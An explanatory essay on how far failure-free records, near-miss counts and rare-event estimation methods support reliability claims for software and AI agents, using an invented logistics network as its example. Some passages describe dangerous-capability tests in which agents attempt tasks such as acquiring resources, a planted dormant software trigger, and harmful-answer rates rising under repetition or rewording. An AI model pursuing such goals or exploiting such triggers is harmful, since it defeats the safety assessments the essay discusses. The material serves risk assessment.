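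Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the classifier's accuracy on randomly chosen pictures of German cats and dogs is 90.7%. Testing more pictures in the same proportions as either test set would make the wrong figure more precise without correcting it.

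An upper confidence bound has the same limitation. A failure rate is a sum over all kinds of situation:

failure rate = *f*₁*q*₁ + *f*₂*q*₂ + *f*₃*q*₃ + …

Here each *f* is how often a situation arises per year, and each *q* is the chance of a failure when it does. A clean record limits the whole sum at the frequencies that applied while the system was running, but it may barely limit *q* for a rare situation.

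Suppose lock-ups in the logistics network can happen only in a crisis, meaning a severe transport shortage caused by something like a dock strike or a flood. The average number of lock-ups a year is then the average number of crises a year multiplied by the chance of a lock-up in a crisis.

### Ten clean years with two crises

Suppose the network has run for ten years without a lock-up and came through two crises in that time. Deals affect one another in a crisis, so each crisis counts as one trial, however many deals it contains. If *q* is the chance of a lock-up in a crisis, the chance of getting through both is (1 − *q*)². Setting this equal to 5% gives *q* = 1 − √0.05, or 78%. (The shortcut 3/*n* would give 150%, because it works only for larger numbers.)

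So the record is consistent with a network that locks up in three out of four crises. The agents also made 3.65 trillion deals in those ten years, but the routine deals don't change the 78%.

| Crises without a lock-up | 95% upper bound on the chance of a lock-up per crisis | Time needed at one crisis every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5 years |
| 2 | 78% | 10 years |
| 5 | 45% | 25 years |
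| 10 | 26% | 50 years |
| 29 | 10% | 145 years |
| 299 | 1% | 1,495 years |

The same record still supports a bound on the total rate of lock-ups, and calculating it doesn't require defining a crisis. By the rule of three, ten years without a lock-up give an upper bound of three per decade. This bound also covers disasters that never happened in those years, since their absence is evidence that they are uncommon. If the network had run for 300 years with only two crises and no lock-ups, the bound would be one lock-up a century, but the bound on the chance of a lock-up in each crisis would still be 78%. The total rate is the right figure for someone who only wants to know how often lock-ups will happen and expects crises to stay as rare as they were.

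But if crises become more common, so do lock-ups. At one crisis every five years, a 78% chance of a lock-up in each means about one lock-up every six years. At two crises a year, it means about three lock-ups every two years, even though the agents are no worse at handling a crisis.

### How the mix changes

A new version of an AI model mainly changes the chance of failure in a given situation. Zhao counts the model, its standing instructions, the documents it can look up and the routing of requests as parts of the system under assessment, so a change to any of them can make old evidence less relevant. Zhao cites Chen and colleagues, who found that versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved very differently. In a network, one firm's update also changes every other firm's operational profile, because their agents now deal with a partner that behaves differently. A firm's clean record can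 therefore lose its value as evidence even if the firm has not changed its own agent.

New partners also make past operation less representative. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the same operating system was much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to measure how demanding a site was. If a foreign carrier joined the network with agents that book trains before berths, when all earlier agents had booked berths first, the network's operators would likewise not know how to measure how demanding the new conditions were.

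Growth in traffic can make shortages common even if every agent stays the same. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, ships arrive independently and unloading times follow an exponential distribution. If traffic rises by 80%, so that a berth is busy 90% of the time instead of 50%, the average number of ships waiting for it rises from 0.5 to 8.1.

Greater autonomy can remove people who helped prevent failures. Suppose dispatchers spent ten years phoning the firms involved whenever several agents had been waiting for an hour. The agents and dispatchers together produced the failure-free record, so it is weak evidence about the agents alone. Car makers' safety standards already allow for human intervention. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) explains that a component's safety level depends partly on how easily a driver could keep control if it failed. The same component may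 therefore need a stricter level in a car with more automation.

The most damaging shift comes from rivals that look for situations in which an agent fails. Suppose an agent gives up its berth if it receives 50 cancellation requests within a second, which happens by chance once in a trillion deals. At a billion deals a day, this happens once every 1,000 days. A rival that discovers the weakness can trigger it every day. The old frequency does not predict the new one, because it comes from a period when nobody gained by sending such requests.

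The mix of situations a system meets can depend on its own behaviour, even if nobody means any harm. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that what people write to a chatbot may depend on its earlier replies, so past conversations alone cannot identify the process that will produce future ones. The same applies to an agent whose offers affect what other agents do next.

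### Does an update reset the record?

Many updates are repairs, but a fix can introduce a worse fault, so Littlewood counts only the failure-free operation since the last change. Littlewood and Strigini also cite evidence that in some large systems, another fix eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

Engineers can often replace a weak part of a machine, test the new one and keep relying on the record of the rest. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this can go wrong even for a mechanical structure, because strengthening one part may shift strain to another that can't bear it. Something similar could happen in the logistics network if a developer makes its agent better at holding scarce berths. The agent would do better in the developer's tests, but other agents would wait longer and lock-ups might become more likely.

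Daniels and Tudor would also restart the count after a change, unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier data. For a whole network, this rule would leave almost no usable data. If 100 developers each update their agents once a month, at different times, the network changes every seven hours on average.

A developer could fairly reply that the updates themselves have a track record. After 120 monthly updates without a lock-up, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the chance that an update leads to a lock-up before the next one. Assessing the practice of updating in this way is reasonable as long as future updates resemble past ones. The bound would not cover a switch to another supplier's model or the first update that lets agents sign contracts without approval.

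### "Proven in use"

Industrial safety engineers have rules for deciding when past operation counts as evidence of safety. The best known are in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical plant. According to *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), a guide from the 61508 Association, users may install equipment not assessed under the standard only if it is "proven in use", or has a history of "prior use" under a related standard. Omron, which makes industrial controls, quotes the central requirement, that the earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or "sufficiently close". If the conditions differ in any way, the claim also needs analysis and testing.

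The standard has four safety levels, and level 4 allows the fewest failures. An annex to the 2010 edition lists how many failure-free hours a continuously running program needs for each level. Ladkin and Littlewood give figures ten times lower because they use the highest failure rate each level allows, while the annex uses the lowest.

| Level | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Clean hours for 95% confidence, Ladkin and Littlewood | Clean hours for 95% confidence, the annex |
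|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 million |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 million |
| 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 3 billion |

Assessors told Ladkin and Littlewood that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their logs and read off a level. Ladkin and Littlewood reply that this generally won't work because the old and new distributions of inputs must be "not merely similar; but identical". They made the same point about the operating system with 100 million failure-free hours.

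Daniels and Tudor give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs lets technicians inspect the program's internal data, and the program stops doing its normal job while they do so. The maker knows the combination, but the customer may not, and the maker's operating logs usually omit maintenance sessions. If the combination occasionally occurs in the customer's plant, the software will occasionally fail, even if the plant's inputs otherwise match those in the logs. Daniels and Tudor add that an attacker can plant such a trigger deliberately, and the software may then work normally for years before it fails.

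A log can also leave out a condition because nobody knows that it matters. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had tried to avoid making a program depend on GPS and assured assessors that it did not. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, describes an invented case of a temperature sensor that fails even though its record includes the dangerous conditions. The supplier has logged over half a million hours without a dangerous failure, enough for level 1. In the old plants, the temperature occasionally shot up to 500°C, and operators responded by shutting the plant down, which restarted the sensor. A new customer's plant gets that hot for a few hours every day and keeps running. Its sensors also contain a replacement chip that reports errors more often in extreme conditions.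 The third time four errors arrive at once, the log overflows and the software stops. In the old plants, the restarts had always prevented this. An assessor had judged the two uses "sufficiently similar", but in the new plant the sensor fails about once every two weeks, some 300 times as often as level 1 allows.

A clean record can still support a bound when the mix of inputs changes, as it does at every plant from year to year. If no situation becomes more than *k* times as frequent as before, and the chance of failure in each stays the same, the sum of *f* × *q* can grow at most *k* times. For example, if no situation became more than twice as common, ten clean years would support a bound of six lock-ups a decade.

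The maintenance mode violates this condition because its trigger never occurred in the record, so no *k* is large enough. The sensor also violates it, because a rare condition became a daily one and the new chip changed the chance of failure. A value of *k* is hard to establish because it has to hold for every situation that could cause a failure, including those nobody has thought of. Until someone knows which differences matter, Ladkin and Littlewood's strict rule is safer than "sufficiently close".

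However, resetting the record after a repair can penalise a company that looks hard for faults, as the rest of Ladkin's story shows. The supplier repairs the sensor thoroughly, but the new version starts with no record. After another half a million failure-free hours, a customer asks for a level 2 sensor, which needs 3 million. The customer would have to wait two or three years. A competitor with poorer logs gets approval by following the recommended development methods, and makes the sale. Keeping the old record would still be worse, because it belongs to a version that has just failed.

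### Modelling the operating domain

If operators could list the kinds of situation and how often each occurs, they could work out how much of an old record still counts as evidence. Wiesbrock proposes a way to build such a list for AI systems that recognise obstacles in front of trains. The modeller first makes a structured list of what a train may encounter, including curves, signals, road crossings and weather, then adds how often each feature occurs and how features depend on one another. Software converts this into a network of linked probabilities and draws test cases in realistic proportions.

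Such a model also lets testers re-weight old results, so the tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs could calculate the German figure of 90.7% without taking another picture. And it helps them set a target for each kind of situation. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector may miss at most 1 in 100 million people on the track. If it misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin, and the two groups are equally common, it roughly meets the target on average but misses people with dark skin twice as often as the target allows. The logistics network could likewise meet an average target while performing poorly in crises.

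Re-weighting works only if the tests cover every situation that occurs with more than negligible frequency. If the tests contain only pictures of cats, re-weighting them provides no evidence about dogs. Wiesbrock's method also assumes that failure is equally likely throughout each class of situations. He admits that modellers can hardly ever ensure this, but argues that a rough profile is better than none. That is probably true for recognising obstacles. A bigger problem for interaction failures is that his simplified railway model leaves out how the moving vehicles affect one another, for example when drivers slow down near a crossing.

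*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the sum of *f* × *q* to a group of AI agents. Three language models read official pages about chemicals and voted on which hazard warnings applied. The researchers assumed that 20% of requests would concern substances with a single warning and the rest substances with several, and estimated that the vote would fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of requests. Varying the 20% between 5% and 35% widens this range to about 2.9% to 6.7%. One can rerun the calculation whenever a model, an instruction or the mix of requests changes, and the researchers suggest doing so before each release.

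The 20% was assumed rather than measured, and the test covered only nine substances. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced the method they build on, also takes the profile as given. It simulates one from benchmark questions and leaves estimating profiles from real use to later work.

An agent's profile is especially hard to measure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls it "open-ended" because an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it. Even with an agreed list, the frequency of rare situations is the hardest to measure. If two crises occur in ten years, the two-sided 95% interval for their rate runs from one every 41 years to one every 17 months.

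Dividing situations into kinds can also hide differences that affect a model's behaviour. Zhao cites an experiment with LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from 2023, whose accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points depending on how researchers formatted the same questions. Agents could likewise behave very differently in two crises that look alike to a dispatcher.

Zhao recommends specifying what every reliability claim covers, including the software version, users and conditions of use, and which changes would require a new assessment. In his example, a company accepts a customer-support system for billing disputes only if the 95% upper bound on severe failures is below 2.5% per conversation. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 120 conversations without a severe failure. Operators of the logistics network could likewise state that their bound holds for the current agents and while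 crises occur at most once every five years. If two crises came within a year, the operators would have reason to stop relying on the bound.

### If all induction has this problem

Someone who accepts failure-free records as evidence of safety could reply that every prediction from experience assumes the future will resemble the past, as the philosopher David Hume pointed out in the 18th century. People still fly despite relying on that assumption. If the objection rules out the agents' record as evidence, it seems to rule out the airliners' record too.

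That would be a good reply to someone who demanded certainty, but some records are less vulnerable to change than others, partly because they contain the dangerous situation many times. The record of the world's airliners includes a great many storms and engine failures, while the logistics network has been through only two crises.

It also helps if the system starts afresh each time. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the example of protection software in some nuclear plants, which reacts to readings over a short period and then returns to its initial state. Nothing left over from one emergency can affect the next, so engineers only need to compare the readings. Agents that remember past deals lack this advantage, as do operating systems, which run for long periods without a reset. Even so, the annex to IEC 61508 calls the statistical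 approach particularly appropriate for operating systems.

Past frequencies are a better guide when the source of danger does not react to the system. Storms are about as common whether or not autopilots handle them well. Drivers, however, may start cutting in front of a driverless car once they learn that it will give way. Rival firms have a direct financial reason to change their agents' behaviour when they find a weakness in the system.

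Finally, a record carries over better if performance declines gradually as conditions change. Lohn found in 2020 that the accuracy of image classifiers fell gradually as pictures became less like those in their training data. Where this holds, engineers can test a system under harsher conditions than it will face and keep a safety margin, as they do with bridges. Littlewood and Strigini object that software usually fails because of a particular combination of events rather than too much stress of one kind. A lock-up is this kind of failure, since a single extra wait can complete a circle of agents waiting for one another.

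## Estimating rare failures from more frequent events

In the invented logistics network, nobody has seen agents wait on each other in a closed circle, but operators would often see circles that nearly closed. For example, three agents might wait in a line until the last one finished its job and freed its berth. These near misses are common enough to count, and several methods use them to estimate how often a closed circle will occur. Each method makes up for missing exposure with an assumption about how the common events relate to the rare one.

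### Near misses over the Potomac

A near miss is a recorded event that could have led to the failure being studied but did not. Multiplying the rate of near misses by the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe gives an estimate of the rate of catastrophes. The rate of near misses can be estimated very well even when that chance is almost unknown, as was the case at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport.

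At Reagan National Airport, near Washington, a helicopter route passed directly beneath a path that airliners used for landing. WFDD's *Plane Crash* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, counted 944,179 commercial operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. On 15,214 occasions, an airliner and a helicopter came close to each other. On 85 of those, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically, an average of one every two weeks. None of them ended in a collision. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft.

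An analyst at the end of 2024 would have known that there were about 26 very close passes a year. The expected time between collisions also depended on the probability that a very close pass would end in a collision.

| Chance that a very close pass becomes a collision | Average time between collisions |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.8 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 38 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 380 years |

No one could tell from the record which row was right. By the rule of three, 85 passes without a collision give an upper bound of 3/85, or 1 in 28, on the chance of a collision per pass. At 26 passes a year, the upper bound is 0.92 collisions a year. Applying the rule directly to the three and a quarter years without a collision gives the same bound, because the number of near misses cancels out, just as the number of deals did for lock-ups. Using all 15,214 events instead of the 85 wouldn't change the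 bound either.

Near misses therefore lower the bound only if the ratio comes from somewhere else, such as other airports. Even the collision does little to narrow the ratio, since one collision in about 85 very close passes is consistent with anything from 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 15.

Using a borrowed ratio also means assuming that whatever kept earlier near misses harmless will keep working. At Washington, that protection was largely people looking out of windows for other aircraft. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes how it failed. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, and had 12 aircraft on his frequency about 90 seconds before the collision. Poor reception cut the word "circling" from his description of the airliner's path to the helicopter crew. The crew told him they could see the airliner and would keep clear of it. When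 he later told them to pass behind it, somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction.

Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, adds that relying on pilots to keep clear of other aircraft by eye had "repeatedly worked as expected", which can make it harder for a busy controller to notice when it is not working. A long run of harmless near misses can therefore make the next one more dangerous, so the ratio between near misses and collisions may change because of the record an analyst would use to estimate it. Investigators found no mechanical fault in either aircraft, and both crews were qualified. The danger came from how the two flights and the controller interacted.

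The counts were still a good reason to act, because a regulator who learns of a very close pass every two weeks doesn't need a precise collision rate to move a helicopter route. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) faults the FAA for not analysing the data sufficiently and for ignoring warnings from local controllers. According to FlightGlobal, the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time.

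Operators of the logistics network could keep a similar count of circles that nearly closed. Nobody yet knows how well such counts predict failures between AI agents, because there is no long-running field log to test them against. The counts would cover only the kind of disaster the operators had in mind, so a fall in nearly closed circles would be no evidence about the risk of a price collapse. People who read the individual reports might spot an unfamiliar pattern, but only if the reporting system accepts events that fit no existing category.

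### Four steps with ten failed attempts each

Some catastrophes require several steps in order, and testers can try each step separately. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, examine this approach for a single AI agent that might complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. Testers prepare the situation at the start of each step, run the agent from there several times and record whether it succeeds. A "clean sheet" is a record in which it never does. (Success is the bad outcome here.)

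Their example comes from tests that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. Phuong and colleagues had put an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of success in one complete run. But a deployed agent might try many times, so Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts it could make with its overall chance of completing the task still below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The calculation below assumes that every setback sends the agent back to the beginning.

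1. Suppose the agent has the same chance *p* of success at each step, which is the worst case for passing all four in a row. Setting the chance of 40 failures, (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, equal to 2.5% gives *p* = 8.8%.
2. The chance of four successes in a row is then 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.
3. In *B* attempts, a run of four can start at *B* − 3 different points, so the chance of at least one such run is at most (*B* − 3)/16,600.
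4. Keeping this below 1% allows 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one step.

A more exact computer-assisted calculation extends the 1% limit to 185 attempts. But if the agent keeps its progress after a setback, it needs only four successes in total, and the same 40 failures support the 1% limit for just 10 attempts. Such an agent, with an 8.8% chance of success at each step, would be over 99.9% likely to finish within 185 attempts.

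The difference grows with the number of attempts. To show that the chance of completion is below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 failed tests if setbacks restart the task, and about 16 million if they don't.

A lock-up could also develop in steps, as one agent after another gets stuck. If agents hold their bookings indefinitely, these steps can accumulate over time. If the booking platform cancels every hold after an hour, the full circle of stuck agents has to form within that hour or start again. Cancelling holds would therefore reduce the risk and also make a given number of failure-free tests stronger evidence that lock-ups are rare.

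The certificate depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the chance of success in a prepared test is at least as high as the chance at the same step in deployment, whatever has happened before. The tests can't check this. The assumption would fail if an agent reached a step in a better position than the one testers prepared, or improved from one attempt to the next. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that estimates from separate steps can understate the success rate for the whole task.

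They also give a counterexample with a hidden common cause. An agent has two attempts at a two-step task and keeps its progress between them. With probability *r*, a factor fixed at the outset makes every attempt succeed. Otherwise, every attempt fails. A test of either step from a fresh start succeeds with probability *r*, so multiplying gives *r*² for the whole task, but the true chance is *r*. If *r* is 1 in 1,000, the product is one in a million and the true chance is 1,000 times higher. Each test measures its step's average success rate correctly, but multiplying the two rates is wrong because the second step is certain to succeed once the first has. In the logistics network, a slow booking platform could be such a common cause, since it would delay every agent at once. Multiplying component failure rates has the same weakness.

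The theory allows for an agent with a memory or help from users, but the published results cover only single agents tested alone. They also exclude any route to the goal that the testers had not listed. A lock-up by a new mechanism would be such a route, so none of the testers' failed attempts would be evidence against it.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Another method extrapolates from the pattern in the worst cases seen so far. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to language models. The paper measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a prompt 9,999 times out of 10,000, a single trial would almost certainly miss the risk, but the elicitation probability measures it.

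The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores from a test, relating the score to the logarithm of the number of prompts needed to find one that high. Extending the line gives the highest elicitation probability to expect among many more prompts. Every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies ln *p* on the line by the same factor, which is two-thirds in the invented figures below.

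| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value. The models were Claude versions from 2024. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

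Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. For comparison, the researchers fitted a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. That method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, and its average error was a factor of about 250. Ordinary prompts mostly determine the curve's shape, and they were a poor guide to the worst prompts.

Jones and colleagues assumed that the mix of prompts would be the same in deployment as in the test. They note that a line fitted through ten points is sensitive to which prompts were sampled. Their largest test deployments were about a thousand times the size of the evaluation set. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but this is untested.

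They studied one model at a time. For the logistics network, the obvious counterpart to an elicitation probability is the length of a wait, since a very long wait looks like a step towards a lock-up. But extrapolation works only if the worst events have the same cause as the less severe ones, and lock-ups have a different cause from ordinary long waits. Most agents wait for a ship to finish unloading, which it eventually does, while agents in a lock-up wait for one another in a closed circle. Suppose one wait in ten lasts over two hours, one in a hundred over four hours, and so on. This pattern would put waits of over 48 hours at one in 10²⁴, or one in nearly three trillion years at a billion deals a day, yet a single lock-up could produce a huge number of them at once.

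### A normal curve and a one-in-a-billion target

Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with a normal curve. Its example is a car's emergency braking system, with a limit of one failure per billion hours. Testers make slight random changes to a camera image many times and record the neural network's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these scores follow a normal distribution, sometimes after a mathematical transformation, the curve gives the chance that the network will choose a wrong answer.

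On a normal curve, one result in a billion lies six standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of 10,000 samples typically lies just under four, so estimating a one-in-a-billion failure rate requires extrapolating beyond the samples. Suppose one alteration in a million makes the network miss a pedestrian, and all other scores follow the curve perfectly. A set of 10,000 samples has a 99% chance of including no such alteration, and the curve might then give a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is 1,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow region of failures and falsely certify an unsafe system, and that the certificate doesn't cover novel events.

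Researchers have been able to check the method only on much more common failures, where it has done well. When they added random typing errors to the input of language models, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution. Even so, one estimate of how often a model would withstand the errors was 94.44%, compared with a true figure of 94.61%. The difference of 0.17 percentage points is small compared with a failure rate of about 5%, but it is 1.7 million times a failure rate of one in a billion.

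To cover more than one image, the testers average the results over many images and add a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality. A margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 billion billion images. Direct testing would need far less data for the same target, about 4.6 billion trials without a failure. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and leave certifying a real one to future work. Their framework assesses each system on its own, so a certificate for each car would not cover a pile-up caused by several cars braking for one another.

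### Making failures common on purpose

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by simulating an altered system in which the event is common, then correcting for the alteration. Suppose a lock-up occurs when three agents are all slow to release their bookings in the same deal, and each is slow in 1 in 100 deals, independently of the others. The true chance of a lock-up is therefore one in a million per deal. Testers could estimate it in three steps.

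1. They alter the simulated agents so that each is slow half the time. One run in eight then ends in a lock-up.
2. They give each lock-up a weight, which is the chance of that run in the real system divided by its chance in the altered one. This is (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million.
3. In 1,000 runs they see about 125 lock-ups. Multiplying 125 by the weight and dividing by 1,000 runs gives one in a million.

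The typical error of this estimate is about 8%. An ordinary simulation would need 143 million runs to be as accurate. In general, if *p*(*x*) is the chance of a run *x* in the real system and *q*(*x*) is its chance in the altered one, the estimate is the average of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all runs of the altered system, counting runs that don't fail as zero.

The altered system must be able to produce every failure that the real one can, and often enough for the failure to appear in the test runs. Suppose a clock fault also causes a lock-up in 1 of every 100,000 deals, and the alteration doesn't make the fault more common. There is a 99% chance that 1,000 runs contain no clock fault. In that case, the testers would still report a rate of 1 in a million, with an apparent error of 8%, when the true rate is 11 in a million. Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this problem under-coverage in *Rare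 Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). More runs won't reveal clock faults if the simulator leaves them out.

### From single words to harmful answers

Early work on language models had trouble finding any failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random inputs would make a model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). Importance sampling had to find inputs that produced the token, and if it found none, the estimate was likely to be zero. They therefore also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and calculating the probability from that distribution.

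Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on very small models, for tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The importance sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens. The activation method's estimates tended to be too high, which is usually the better error for a safety decision.

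Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) later estimated how likely models are to answer a fixed request harmfully, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They made unsafe versions of five models by shifting their internal activations, then reweighted those versions' answers to estimate the original models' probabilities. Their method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Such rare answers matter when people use a model heavily. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

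An estimate for one request may not hold even for a paraphrase of it. When Angell and colleagues reworded a request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from just under one in a million to 19%. Their tests covered only single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

Yang and colleagues have estimated the rarest events so far. They alter a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to make a chosen event more likely. They tested this method on two small models with over 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For the rarest events, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. That is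 precise enough to be useful for a one-in-a-billion event, though it would be poor for a common one.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Instead of reweighting, testers can divide a rare event into stages. Suppose one simulated run in ten reaches a line of two waiting agents, one in ten of those reaches a line of three, and so on. The probability of getting through six stages is then one in a million. At each stage, testers copy the runs that got furthest and continue the copies from there, so they need only enough runs to measure a one-in-ten chance each time.

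Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated in stages how often prompts make a model produce extremely long answers. Their method needs no access to a model's internals, and they tried it on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models. An estimate required as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the researchers say the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

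Using stages also requires a measure of how close a run is to failure. *SCARCE* (2026) argues that designing this measure requires detailed knowledge of the failure, and proposes learning it from data instead. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy". Yang and colleagues found that that paper's method produced no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

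These language-model studies each estimated the behaviour of a single model. Reweighting would be difficult for agents from rival firms, because testers would need the probability of every message in both the real and the altered system. Angell and colleagues count needing access to a model's weights as a limitation even for one model. The corrections also multiply over a long exchange. If the altered agents' probabilities differ from the real ones by 10% at each of 100 steps, always in the same direction, the total correction for that run is a factor of nearly 14,000, so a few runs could dominate the estimate.

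*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends exploring rare failures with hostile tests and deliberate interventions rather than many repetitions under normal conditions. Such tests can show that a lock-up is possible and how it starts, but without weights or stages they don't show how often it would happen in normal use. Even a good estimate would apply only to the agent versions tested.

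For the logistics network, stages look more promising than reweighting. The longest line of waiting agents is easy to measure, and the testers could continue runs from saved states without knowing the probability of each message. They would still need a realistic simulation of the whole network. They would also miss a lock-up if a clock fault stopped all the agents at once, because no line would grow beforehand.
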